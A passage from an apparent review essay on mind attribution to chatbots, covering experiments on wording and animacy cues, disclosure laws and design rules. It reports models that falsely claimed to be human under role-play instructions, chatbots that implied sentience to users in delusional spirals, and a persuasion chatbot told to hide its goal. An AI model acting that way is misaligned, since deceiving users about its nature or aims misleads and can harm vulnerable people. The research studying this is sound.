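where *R*² is the share of the feature's variation that the other seven can predict. They accepted any value below 10. That is a lenient limit, since a value of 10 would mean that the other features predicted 90% of the variation. Some of the credit given to self-reflection could therefore belong to another feature.

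The main result also depends partly on how the study defined its terms. Kang and colleagues defined self-reflection as recognising oneself as a distinct entity and reflecting on one's internal states, and they gave respondents a short explanation of subjective consciousness before the survey. Respondents who rated passages about internal states highly may have been matching the text to that explanation. Even so, they were responding only to words, because the survey contained no voice, face or timing cues.

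How other people describe an AI can also affect how much mind it seems to have. In four experiments with 2,702 people, Anthis and co-authors (2025) described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing it as sentient led people to attribute more thought and emotion to it than describing it as autonomous did. But subtler wording may have no effect. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) gave 529 people news stories that described language models in either humanlike or computational terms, and found no effect on the mental capacities people attributed to the models. Readers can easily miss a metaphor in a news story, whereas a statement that an AI has feelings comes close to giving them an answer to the questionnaire.

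### Combining words with other cues

Few experiments vary a chatbot's wording separately from its other cues. In an experiment published in 2018, Theo Araujo gave one chatbot the name "Jamie" and informal language, and another a machine-like name and formal language. According to Borges and Gill, the chatbot named Jamie increased social presence and both deliberate and automatic anthropomorphism. But the name and the language changed together, so either could have caused the increases.

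Seeger, Pfeiffer and Heinzl separated these cues and added a third kind in *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents* (2021). They showed 496 German speakers a screenshot of a conversation and told them that the chatbot was a computer program. They varied whether the chatbot had a human identity (the name "Laura" and a photograph), conversational wording ("I", "me" and phrases such as "Oh, I am sorry") and nonverbal cues (emoticons and an "is typing" indicator), and they tested every combination.

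Participants then rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 on whether it had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness, desires, beliefs and emotions. Unlike most chatbot studies, this one measured mind attribution directly. The table shows the average ratings.

| Other humanlike cues | Without nonverbal cues | With nonverbal cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.53 | 2.10 |
| Conversational wording | 2.67 | 2.85 |
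| Name and photograph | 2.56 | 2.85 |
| Both | 2.47 | 2.60 |

On their own, emoticons and a typing indicator made the chatbot seem to have less of a mind, by 0.57 points after the researchers adjusted for the chatbot's task and differences between participants. Adding conversational wording raised the effect of these nonverbal cues by 0.80 points, to +0.23. Adding the name and photograph instead raised it by 0.87 points, to +0.30. Both changes were reliable.

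Seeger and colleagues conclude that nonverbal cues help when a chatbot combines them with one of the other two kinds. The evidence supports only part of this, because the harm disappeared in those combinations but neither effect (+0.23 and +0.30) differed reliably from zero. The evidence of harm is not overwhelming either. The unadjusted drop was 0.43 points, and the published averages and spreads suggest it would have fallen just short of statistical significance.

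The drop may have happened because an emoticon looks out of place in an impersonal message. The complaints about Apple's lamp and the animated counsellor also suggested that people dislike cues that don't match. But the experiment provides little evidence about animacy, because a typing indicator in a screenshot doesn't move or make anyone wait.

On its own, conversational wording also raised the rating by only about 0.1 points. A phrase like "Oh, I am sorry" is a much smaller change than a paragraph about the chatbot's inner life, and many people may not have noticed it. In a separate check, 48% of people who saw a version without conversational wording said that it had some, compared with 91% of those who saw a version with it. Any chatbot that answers in sentences may already seem to speak in a human way.

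The task mattered more than any single kind of cue. A chatbot that helped someone with stress scored 0.64 points higher than one that controlled devices in the home. Conversations about stress and heating use almost entirely different words, so language partly explains the effect of the task. Seeger and colleagues prefer to explain it by the user's need for company and understanding. People more inclined to anthropomorphise in general also gave higher ratings.

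### What brief contact with a chatbot does

Contact with a chatbot can lead people to attribute more mind to it, even if its design doesn't change. The main evidence comes from four experiments in *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026). The work began with *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT* (2023), which appeared within four months of ChatGPT's release. The later experiments also used other models, including Claude and LLaMA.

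One of the researchers summarises the results in QOSHE's *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026). Some participants read short examples of a chatbot's replies, and others chatted with it. This exposure generally raised ratings of agency and sometimes of experience. Surprisingly, reading examples sometimes had a larger effect than chatting.

This is some of the best evidence that words can be enough to make a chatbot seem to have a mind. Printed examples don't move, pause, speak or respond to the reader. If a live exchange were the main trigger, chatting should have had a larger effect than reading. But the examples still show a chatbot answering somebody, so they don't remove responsiveness altogether.

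The researchers' explanation also fits the survey by Kang and colleagues. Many participants who chatted with the system used it like a search engine, asking factual questions, while the prepared examples showed more humour, creativity and unusual reasoning. If displays of knowledge make a chatbot seem less conscious, a few minutes of factual questions are unlikely to make it seem to have a mind.

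This could also help explain why a 15-minute chat with a Replika companion did not clearly change how much mind people saw in AI. The participants were visitors to a fair or a museum, and they may not have had much to say to a companion. "Exposure" can also mean very different things, and an experiment that compares some contact with none can't show which part of the contact mattered.

People who had used chatbots more before the experiments also tended to attribute more mind to them. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern. In their data, believing that AI could be conscious correlated at about 0.3 with both knowledge of language models and how often people used them. Using chatbots might make people see more mind in them, or people who see a mind in chatbots might enjoy using them more.

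### Memory and the user's own traits

What people see in a chatbot depends partly on what they want from it. In Jacobs's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, loneliness predicted how much people thought language models could feel, but not how much they thought the models could plan and act. The link depended on how much people had used these models before.

Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, compared many user traits at once by simulating 23,400 text conversations. Language models played both the users and the assistants. The researchers gave each simulated user a short description, such as "You are outgoing and talkative", and varied the assistant's style and whether it remembered facts about the user. Another program counted how many of the user's messages treated the assistant as having a mind.

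About 34% of user messages treated the assistant as if it had a mind. Nine of the 13 user traits raised this figure, led by attachment anxiety (13 percentage points), extraversion (12) and an unmet need for company (10). Telling the assistant to flatter and agree with the user had almost no effect on the user's messages, although it made the assistant write as if it had a mind more often, by 15 percentage points.

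Memory raised attribution by 3 points on average. The increase was 9 points when GPT-6.1 Sol played the user and 4 when GPT-6-luna did, with little or no difference for the other two models. Simulated users did not know that the assistant had this information and often asked how it knew, which the researchers counted as treating the assistant as having a mind. Without such questions, the average effect fell to 1.8 points.

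These results are hypotheses about people, because a model given a description of an anxious user may just act it out. Describing the user as inexperienced with AI raised attribution, and so did describing them as experienced. The effect of attachment anxiety ranged from 2 to 24 points depending on the model. A language model also has no evolved agent detector, so the simulation can't test whether humans have one.

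The result on the assistant's style is the most likely to mislead. It suggests that users don't care how a chatbot talks about itself, but human readers in Kang and colleagues' survey often did. Yan and colleagues cite an earlier project in which the AI's attributes mattered much more to real users than to simulated ones. Their own method may therefore overstate the importance of user traits and understate that of the assistant's words.

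Memory could also matter because it gives a chatbot a lasting place in someone's life. Borges and Gill argue that what happens outside the chat window now matters more than a name or a typing indicator inside it. Borges built an assistant called Liv, gave it a phone number and added it to group chats with friends. One friend was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photograph of her baby. The evidence is Borges's own experience and 12 interviews with people in the chats, without a comparison group, so it can't show whether the phone number, the group chat or Liv's messages caused her reaction.

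### Three positions on animacy cues

The disagreement about animacy cues is easier to see in a simple equation. Let *W* be 0 for a chatbot with crude, prewritten replies and 1 for one with fluent replies. Let *C* be 0 without animacy cues and 1 with them. The average mind rating is then

rating = *a* + *w* × *W* + *c* × *C* + *i* × *W* × *C*

Adding animacy cues to the crude chatbot raises its rating by *c*. Adding them to the fluent one raises it by *c* + *i*.

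| Position | Effect on a crude chatbot, *c* | Effect on a fluent chatbot, *c* + *i* |
|---|---|---|
| Animacy cues drive mind attribution | Large | Large |
| They amplify what language starts | Small | Larger |
| They add little once language is fluent | Possibly large | Close to zero |

The view that animacy cues drive people to see minds in things is well supported for objects such as triangles, lamps and furry lumps, which have no words and can be judged only by how they look and behave. The evidence is much weaker for chatbots. People attribute thinking to ChatGPT even though it doesn't move, and printed examples of its replies are enough to raise their ratings.

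Several results are consistent with amplification. A moderate delay made a chatbot more appealing when it expressed sympathy, but the experiment did not measure mind attribution. Seeger and colleagues found that the effect of nonverbal cues depended on what accompanied them, but they found no reliable benefit in any combination. Voice is a more promising case, since an expressive voice made human speakers seem more thoughtful than a transcript did.

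The third position fits the experiments on animated characters. A character's nods did not raise its ratings for rapport or empathy, and attentive language raised a counsellor's empathy ratings more than mimicry did. Both characters already spoke fluently, so these experiments estimate only *c* + *i*. They were also small, and neither measured mind attribution directly. There was probably room for an effect, since people usually rate a chatbot's capacity to feel near the bottom of the scale.

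For text chatbots, the evidence favours the third position, because the words and the topic affect mind attribution more clearly than typing indicators or pauses do. For voice, amplification remains plausible, because nobody has properly tested an expressive voice with users who know they are talking to a machine. No experiment has yet compared words with animacy cues over a wide enough range of both to settle the question.

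### An experiment to separate them

*The Embodied Hijack* proposes a test in which everyone uses the same language model and is told that it is not conscious. One group gets text only, while the other gets a version that has a synthetic voice and refers to itself in the first person. The paper predicts that both groups will give similar answers about whether the system has a mind, but that the second group will treat it more like a person while using it, for example by confiding in it more.

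That design could show a split between belief and behaviour, but it changes the voice and the words together. If the second group confided more, the reason could be the voice or the word "I". Researchers would need to vary the two separately, and to include a chatbot with crude replies so that they could estimate *c* as well as *c* + *i*.

A better design would have three kinds of reply: crude prewritten ones, fluent impersonal ones, and fluent ones in which the chatbot reflects on itself and expresses emotion. Each kind would be presented as plain text, with an expressive voice and a face that responds to the user, or with the same voice and a face that replays responses it made to somebody else. Comparing the two faces would show whether the face has to respond to the user or only has to look lively. If the voice and face together had an effect, a follow-up could test them separately.

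A face could change what people say to a chatbot, and so what it answers. To prevent this, researchers could have participants choose their messages from a fixed list and give each message the same prepared reply with or without the face. The replies would still depend on what the user chose, but the conversation would be less natural.

The experiment would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, which is about 0.4 points on the scale that Seeger and colleagues used, the researchers would need about 350 people to compare two equal groups. They would need about 1,400 to test whether the effect of animacy cues differs by that amount between crude and fluent chatbots, because that test compares two differences. The third position also predicts an effect close to zero, so the researchers should decide in advance how small an effect would count as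 negligible.

Participants would rate the chatbot's agency and experience separately. They could also play the object-description game from the experiment on hesitation, which tests whether people take the chatbot's point of view into account without asking them if it has one. If the voice and face changed how people played but not how they rated the chatbot, that would support the claim that the impression of a mind can persist despite a sincere denial.

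## Calibrated beliefs and what disclosure can do for them

People can attribute too much of a mind to a chatbot or too little. Mind attribution is calibrated when people's confidence that a system has particular mental capacities matches the evidence. The usual remedy for miscalibration is disclosure, or telling users that they are dealing with an AI system. The European Union and 12 US states have passed laws that require disclosure, but a notice can help only if it corrects the user's mistaken belief.

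### One capacity at a time

A user can be right about one of a chatbot's capacities and wrong about another. Some chatbots keep notes on earlier conversations, while others start afresh each time. A user who overestimates a chatbot's memory may assume it remembers last month's talk about an allergy and get dangerous advice about dinner. One who underestimates its memory may tell it things they would never want it to bring up again.

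| Capacity | What a user can check | Cost of attributing too much | Cost of attributing too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering | The settings, or a question about an earlier chat | Relying on details it no longer has | Sharing secrets on the assumption that it will forget them |
| Planning | Whether it completes tasks with many steps | Reading a hidden scheme into a clumsy answer | Leaving an AI agent alone with an email account |
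| Feeling | Nothing that settles the question | Staying in a conversation so as not to hurt it | Mistreating something that can suffer, if it turns out that it can |

In the most alarming known cases, people attribute too much feeling to chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who became caught up in delusions while using chatbots. All 19 treated the chatbot as sentient in their messages and expressed a bond with it. The chatbots seemed to encourage them. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience in its next three messages. The study included these people because of their delusions, so we can't tell from their logs how common such beliefs are.

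Using a chatbot gives people some chance to correct their beliefs about whether it thinks, but not about whether it feels. In their second video experiment, Chen and colleagues had people answer eight factual questions with help from Theta, a fictitious chatbot that contradicted itself in half its answers. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already used Theta rated language models' cognitive capacities at 5.41 out of 7, compared with 5.83 for those who had not. The difference was similar among viewers of the tool video, but the effect was not reliable across all groups combined. Ratings of emotional capacities did not change. Contradictory answers about a topic such as scuba diving give users a reason to doubt a chatbot's reasoning, but no information about whether it feels.

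Calibration also depends on how sure people are. In the first experiment, people who watched any of the three videos were more confident in their ratings than people who watched none (4.95 versus 4.47 out of 7), although the average rating hardly differed. Some of that confidence may have been justified, because every video explained how the models learn from data. But the companion video also raised ratings without offering new evidence about the models, so some viewers probably became more confident in a belief they had less reason to hold.

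Most surveys don't separate how confident people are that a chatbot is conscious from how conscious they think it is. When someone rates ChatGPT's consciousness at 6 out of 100, they may mean that it is almost certainly not conscious, or that it is definitely conscious but only faintly. Only the first view is close to what most experts think.

### The dispute over whether AI can feel

Nobody can say with authority whether chatbots feel anything. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its Claude models have moral status, that is, whether their interests matter for their own sake. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. Business Standard reported both positions in October 2026, when Anthropic announced a ban on needless cruelty towards its models. Anthropic does not claim that its models feel anything, so the two companies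 differ mainly over how sure anyone can be.

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the uncertainty to rival theories of consciousness. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system organises its processing, so a computer could have it. The philosopher David Chalmers takes that possibility seriously, but argues that current language models lack several plausible requirements for consciousness, such as unified agency and a "global workspace" that shares information across the system. Biological naturalists think consciousness depends on the physical powers of living things. If they are right, a chatbot could imitate every outward sign of feeling without feeling anything.

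Experts who disagree about theories of consciousness mostly doubt that existing AI systems are conscious. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, before ChatGPT, 3.39% accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, and 82.42% rejected or leaned against it. In a later survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. A calibrated user would therefore assign a low but nonzero probability that today's chatbots are conscious, and would expect to revise it.

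Company statements are weak evidence for or against chatbot sentience. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, points out that Replika's makers advertise an "empathetic friend" but state on a help page that Replika is not sentient. Peters adds that expressing concern about AI welfare can benefit a company by making it look ethically prepared. A company that sells AI to offices also benefits if its customers never worry about whether the software suffers.

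Researchers can test calibration without settling whether chatbots are conscious. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) proposes showing people the same model under four interface conditions and asking how likely it is to be conscious. Because the model doesn't change, any sharp differences in their answers must come from the way people judge.

Suppose someone gives a probability of 10% when the model writes and 40% when it has a voice and a face. The estimates are 30 points apart, so at least one of them must be 15 points or more away from the probability that the evidence warrants, whatever that is. In general, the larger error is at least

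(highest estimate − lowest estimate) / 2

A person can pass this test and still be badly wrong, for example by answering 90% every time. The interface must also leave the model unchanged. A separate program that reads the text aloud meets this condition, but a full-duplex speech model is a different model and might warrant a different answer.

Existing comparisons between products don't meet that condition. *Digital Companionship* (2025) found that users' average rating of their chatbot's sentience was 5.43 for Replika and 2.14 for ChatGPT. The two groups had almost the same "cognitive trust" in their chatbots (4.56 and 4.49), so Replika users did not rate their chatbot much higher on everything. But the products differ, and people who want a companion may choose Replika because they are more inclined to see feelings in it.

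### How a belief about one capacity spreads to another

Calibrating each capacity separately is hard because people infer one capacity from another. Four experiments in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) show how far these inferences can go. The 2,702 participants read about an autonomous or sentient AI, an imaginary assistant called Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, then decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In the sentient version, it felt intense pleasure at the breeze.

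In the first experiment, participants learned only whether Corion was autonomous. Those who read that it was autonomous rated its sentience about 30 points higher, out of 100, than those who read that it was not. In the second experiment, participants learned only whether Corion was sentient, and reading that it was sentient raised their ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points.

The inference from autonomy to sentience nearly disappeared when people had information about both. In the first experiment, the description of Corion's autonomy accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how sentient it seemed. In the third and fourth, where everyone also read whether Corion was sentient, it accounted for about 2% of the variation left after allowing for that information. A company that advertises an agent's autonomy may therefore lead people to think it can feel, unless the company also says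 whether it can. This comparison is between separate experiments, though, and real users don't receive established facts about a chatbot's inner life.

The ideas of autonomy and sentience both made people somewhat more likely to think that AIs deserve moral consideration, for example that damaging one without its consent is wrong. Autonomy made AI seem more threatening in all three experiments that varied it, but sentience did so in only one of three. Neither had a consistent effect on support for banning advanced AI. These effects were much smaller than those on mind ratings, which is unsurprising because participants rating Corion's mind could largely repeat what they had just read.

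### Whether a mistaken belief can do some good

Some people who call a chatbot conscious don't hold a belief that disclosure needs to correct. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes behind such remarks. A Replika fan might say it to show loyalty to other fans, and a role-player might imagine it during a game. A cautious person might treat chatbots as conscious in case they are, without judging that they are. Information is most likely to help a newcomer, who might sincerely infer consciousness from a fluent conversation but change their mind on hearing the counterevidence. Someone with a delusion would explain that evidence away.

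Peters also asks whether an irrational belief in a chatbot's consciousness can help someone gain or keep knowledge, using the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti's idea of "epistemic innocence". An irrational belief is epistemically innocent if it brings the person a significant epistemic benefit, such as better understanding or memory, and a less irrational belief that would bring the same benefit isn't available.

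According to Peters, two kinds of user can meet both conditions. People who know very little about AI may be unable to make sense of a fluent but mindless machine. Believing that the chatbot is conscious gives them an explanation they can use, and keeps them curious instead of confused. People who are isolated or bereaved may tell a seemingly conscious listener about their lives, which helps them preserve their memories and their sense of who they are. They could lose that support if they gave up the belief.

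Peters does not extend the excuse to people who know better but find the belief entertaining, or to developers who profit from it. Both groups have a more accurate belief available and could tolerate it.

The argument is weakest on the second condition. A lonely person might get the same help from writing a diary, or from talking to a chatbot they regard as a character. Peters cites research in which people who saw more consciousness in companion chatbots also reported more social benefits, but this is a correlation, and it concerns wellbeing more than knowledge. Peters also accepts that the harms of a delusion may vastly outweigh its benefits. The argument is more convincing as a reason not to blame such users than as a reason not to correct their beliefs. It also puts more responsibility on developers, since a chatbot built to seem conscious makes it harder for users to form an accurate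 belief.

### The case for telling people

The argument that disclosure will calibrate users' beliefs needs four premises:

1. Some users don't know that they are talking to an AI.
2. A notice will tell them.
3. Once people know that it is an AI, they will attribute about as much mind to it as the evidence warrants.
4. What they believe on reflection will also govern how they respond during the conversation.

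The first premise is true in some settings. A caller to a company's helpline may not be able to tell a synthetic voice from a human one, and someone on a dating site may have no reason to suspect software. Learning the truth can matter a great deal in such cases. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026), a paper on support for caregivers, cites research in which people found AI-written empathy convincing until they learned its source.

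In a chatbot app, almost everyone already knows. The formula used earlier for voices shows how little a notice can then achieve. A perfect notice reduces *p*, the proportion of users who think they are talking to a human, to zero. If people rate a human's mind at *H* and a machine's at *C*, this lowers the average rating by

*p* × (*H* − *C*)

With the earlier agency figures of 94 for a human and 30 for a machine, a disclosure notice would lower the average by about 26 points on a phone line where 40% of callers mistake the machine for a human, and by about 1 point in an app where 1.5% of users do. The notice does not change *C*, the amount of mind that people see in something they know to be a machine.

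The third premise is about *C*, and people can infer little about *C* from knowing only that a chatbot is an AI. Dogs aren't human either, and few people conclude from this that dogs can't feel. Some people think that AI systems have feelings, and telling them that a chatbot is an AI gives them no reason to change their minds.

A fuller explanation may not help much either. Chen and colleagues' machine video explained how language models generate text, but it did not reliably lower ratings of the models' mental capacities. Ratings of emotional capacities had little room to fall, however, because people who saw no video already rated them very low. The video did seem to make people warier of a chatbot's answers, even though it did not reliably change their views of its mind. When Theta contradicted itself, people who had watched the video gave the same answer as Theta 57% of the time, compared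 with 62% across all groups.

Moving shapes still look alive to people who know they aren't, which conflicts with the fourth premise. In a post for Uehiro Oxford, Reinecke doubts that a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" protects users from anthropomorphism, and suspects that better-designed warnings may fail too. Even if the impression of a mind persists, disclosure could still help people avoid acting on it, just as someone who knows that a stick in water only looks bent won't try to straighten it.

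### A label that told people nothing new

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a prominent AI label in live conversations (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 government policies. All participants used the same model, with the same instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them.

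The groups differed only in the disclosure they saw. One group saw none. A second saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label, but the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

| Disclosure | Average change in support for the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
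| None | +12.6 |
| AI label | +13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | +6.3 |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided in advance to treat a difference of less than 3.7 points as negligible, because an experiment can fail to find an effect simply by being too small. In their statistical model, the label changed persuasion by 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08, well inside that limit. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found the conversation.

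People had noticed the label, since 97.8% of those shown it remembered it. But 98% to 99% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the group without a label thought they had seen one.

The quoted instructions gave people information they could not have guessed so easily. Seeing them roughly halved the change in people's opinions. It also made people argue back more in their heads and rate the chatbot about 5 points colder out of 100. The card revealed the stated aim, the method and the order to conceal it together, so the experiment can't show which of them had this effect.

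Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured persuasion but not mind attribution, and disclosure could affect the two differently. People who learn that a campaign wrote the chatbot's instructions might see it as a mouthpiece with no opinions of its own, or they might think it had been hiding its purpose and attribute more agency to it. In a follow-up, researchers could ask both groups whether the chatbot wanted to change their minds and whether it could want anything.

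### Reminders in the middle of a conversation

People who know they are talking to an AI might lose sight of that as a conversation becomes more personal. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) therefore calls for frequent reminders, instead of a single disclosure, that users are chatting with an AI system and that it has clear limits.

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that such reminders may fail or even do harm. They start from the premise that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* summarises the paper.

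Knowing that a chatbot isn't human may even strengthen users' attachment to it. People confide in chatbots partly because software won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes people feel closer. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo infer that a reminder could lead users to reveal more and so become more attached. The radio station WUWM also reports a concern that what people tell chatbots lacks the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer.

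Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that repeatedly reminding people that a chatbot isn't human may make them feel more alone if they feel that only the chatbot supports them. They warn that, in the most extreme cases, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts, because a person may want to leave this reality to join the chatbot. They mention a young person whose final message expressed such a wish, but one case can't show that a reminder causes it.

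The claim that reminders cause distress is plausible even if users already know that the chatbot isn't human, because a familiar fact can hurt when someone brings it up. A widower hasn't forgotten that his wife is dead, but he may still dread a form that asks for his marital status. The claim about attachment is weaker, because the fact that people confide in something they know to be software does not show that a reminder leads them to confide more.

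Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to do less harm in less emotional conversations, and call for research on when to send them and when to pause them. A study could assign willing adults to no reminders, reminders at fixed times, or reminders only during neutral topics, with support for anyone who becomes distressed. It would need to measure loneliness and attachment as well as beliefs about the chatbot's capacity to feel, since a reminder could make those beliefs more accurate but leave the person feeling worse.

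### What the law requires

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots. As enacted, it requires a clear notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could otherwise mistake it for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the operator must tell them that they are talking to an AI. By default, the operator must also remind the minor at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

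New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires reminders for adults too. The operator must tell users at the start of a conversation that they are not communicating with a human, though it need not do so more than once a day. If the conversation continues, it must repeat the notice at least every three hours.

With a three-hour interval, most people will never see a repeat. Participants in the four-week chatbot trial described earlier exchanged about 11 messages a day, which takes far less than three hours. The repeats will mostly reach people who talk to a companion for much of an evening. Those users may most need an interruption, but they may also include many of the isolated people whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about.

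Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws of California, Hawaii and New York are in force. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Most of the laws cover only chatbots that have humanlike features and keep up a relationship over several conversations, but five cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. Every law except Hawaii's exempts chatbots for business or other narrow purposes.

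All 12 laws require a clear disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, and a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. Some states require the disclosure only at the start, while others require it throughout long conversations. Ten laws add protections for minors, some of which limit what a chatbot may do. Several laws forbid chatbots to pose as mental health professionals. Washington also requires providers to stop a chatbot from telling any user that it is human, a rule that several other states apply only to minors.

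Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, no later than the start of the interaction. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. If 98% of users recognise a chatbot without a label, a provider might argue that the exception covers it. The duty would then matter most on phone lines and in messaging services, where people are less likely to know already that they are dealing with an AI.

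These disclosure rules are about identity, so a provider can comply without saying what the system remembers, what goals it has or whether there is any reason to think it feels. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that lawmakers borrow from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require each advertisement to name its sponsor and, if it is targeted using personal data, to explain how its audience is chosen. For persuasive chatbots, the equivalent would be a statement of purpose and instructions that regulators could audit.

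### Asking the chatbot what it is

A label on a website disappears when another company uses the same model to answer phone calls. *Disclosure By Design*, whose authors work mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore argues that models should say they are AI whenever a user directly asks. People who enjoy role-play could continue uninterrupted, and anyone in doubt could check. But this does nothing for people who never think to ask, such as parents who hear a cloned voice claiming to be their kidnapped child.

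The researchers tested whether six models already do this in writing. They wrote 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", and combined each with 35 system prompts, the background instructions that a company gives a model before the user arrives. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 7,000 tests per model. For the two models that also accept speech, they used six synthetic voices, for a total of 42,000 spoken tests.

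| Background instruction | How often the models said they were AI, in text |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Almost always, for most models |
| Play a named person, such as a 20-year-old called Jane | Less than half the time, for most models |
| Play the person and never break character | Less often still |
| Play the person and never admit to being an AI | Below 1.5% for every model |

Evasive answers counted as failures, such as one model's reply, "Nah, I don't really 'identify' as anything." Other answers were outright false, including one that described the model as "your totally normal, completely human friend". Even with an added instruction to always disclose when asked, the disclosure rate stayed below 25% when another instruction forbade disclosure.

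The high rates for helpful assistants show that models can answer honestly when asked what they are. The low rates for role-play are worrying because a companion chatbot usually plays a named person. Such a chatbot may be least likely to disclose what it is when users are most inclined to see a mind in it.

Disclosure rates also varied by product and medium. The model from Hume, a voice company, disclosed much less often than the others, even as a helpful assistant. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in writing, while Hume's model showed no consistent pattern. These are older models, and the test consisted of one question in English with no prior conversation, so the exact rates may not apply to current chatbots or to long, intimate conversations.

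The researchers suggest training models to treat honesty about identity as a rule that no background instruction can override, or adding filters that detect the question and correct the answer. Developers already use both methods to prevent other harmful outputs, though determined users sometimes get round them.

Even a model that always passed this test could leave users with mistaken beliefs about its mind. The researchers treat "Are you my girlfriend?" as a question about a role and let a chatbot answer yes as long as it admits to being an AI when asked. A user who already knows the chatbot is an AI is more likely to ask whether it missed them. To answer honestly, the chatbot would have to say whether it keeps any record of them between conversations, which its makers know, and whether it can feel anything, which most experts doubt and nobody can yet settle.

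## Design rules for the cues themselves

A chatbot can tell a user that it is an AI and still sigh when the user says goodbye. Designers or lawmakers could change the cues themselves rather than rely on disclosure. They could remove humanlike cues altogether, allow only those that show something the system is really doing, let users switch them off, or restrict them for children and in companion products.

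Ethicists have written more about whether humanlike design is harmful than about which of these rules to adopt. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) searched five databases and three preprint repositories and found 22 relevant studies of chatbots from the language-model era. Most treated humanlike design as a risk, because it can deceive people, make them rely on a chatbot too much or exploit their attachment to it. Some defended it as a way to support users' autonomy, wellbeing and inclusion. Few connected observed effects on users to specific advice for designers or lawmakers. The review did not grade the studies' quality, so the number of ethicists worried about a harm is weak evidence of how common the harm is.

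### Removing humanlike cues

The best-known case for removing these cues is Mustafa Suleyman's 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. Suleyman warns of "seemingly conscious AI", a system that shows the outward signs of consciousness whether or not it is conscious. He thinks developers could soon build one by combining fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, claims of subjective experience and the ability to set goals. He argues that people would then start to campaign for its rights without evidence that it feels anything. He wants companies to build AI that presents itself only as AI, never claims to suffer, and is as useful as possible while showing as few signs of consciousness as possible.

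If a chatbot's sigh, like a moving shape, gives an impression of a mind that persists even when users know better, disclosure won't dispel it. The only sure way to prevent the impression is to remove the sigh.

But most of Suleyman's ingredients involve language, memory and behaviour, so a chatbot could keep them even if a company deleted every typing indicator and animated face. Humanlike language is much harder to remove than those cues, because a chatbot that answers in sentences already seems to speak like a person.

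Plain designs also create impressions, so removing a cue can replace one impression with another. A flat synthetic voice made speakers seem colder than a transcript did, and one viewer thought Apple's plain lamp was staring.

Another objection is that if a future system could suffer, training it never to say so would remove one possible warning. Suleyman could reply that claims of suffering are poor evidence, since a language model learns to talk about suffering from human writing. That reply is strong for today's chatbots, but it is also a reason not to treat a chatbot's trained denial of suffering as evidence.

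### Turning cues up or down

In *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) argue that designers should treat humanlike cues as adjustable. Their framework has four kinds of cue: perceptual (such as a face), linguistic (such as "I" or "maybe"), behavioural (such as pursuing a goal) and cognitive (such as expressing uncertainty). Each runs from low to high. Designers can raise or lower the overall intensity, a parameter called α, to match what the system can do.

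Humanlike cues are sometimes useful. For example, a simulated patient in a medical training exercise may need to wince. Xiao and colleagues cite work on realistic training for education, virtual healthcare consultations and legal tools for people without legal training. They also warn that a face causes discomfort when it looks more capable than the system behind it, which fits the complaints about mismatched voices and gestures.

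The weakness is that α is a single number, while users can be right about one capacity and wrong about another. Suppose increasing α from 0 to 1 raises people's ratings of a chatbot's planning by 40 points and their ratings of its feeling by 20. If the chatbot plans well but there is no evidence that it feels, the designer wants all of the first increase and none of the second, and no value of α gives both. Designers would have to adjust each cue and measure each belief separately.

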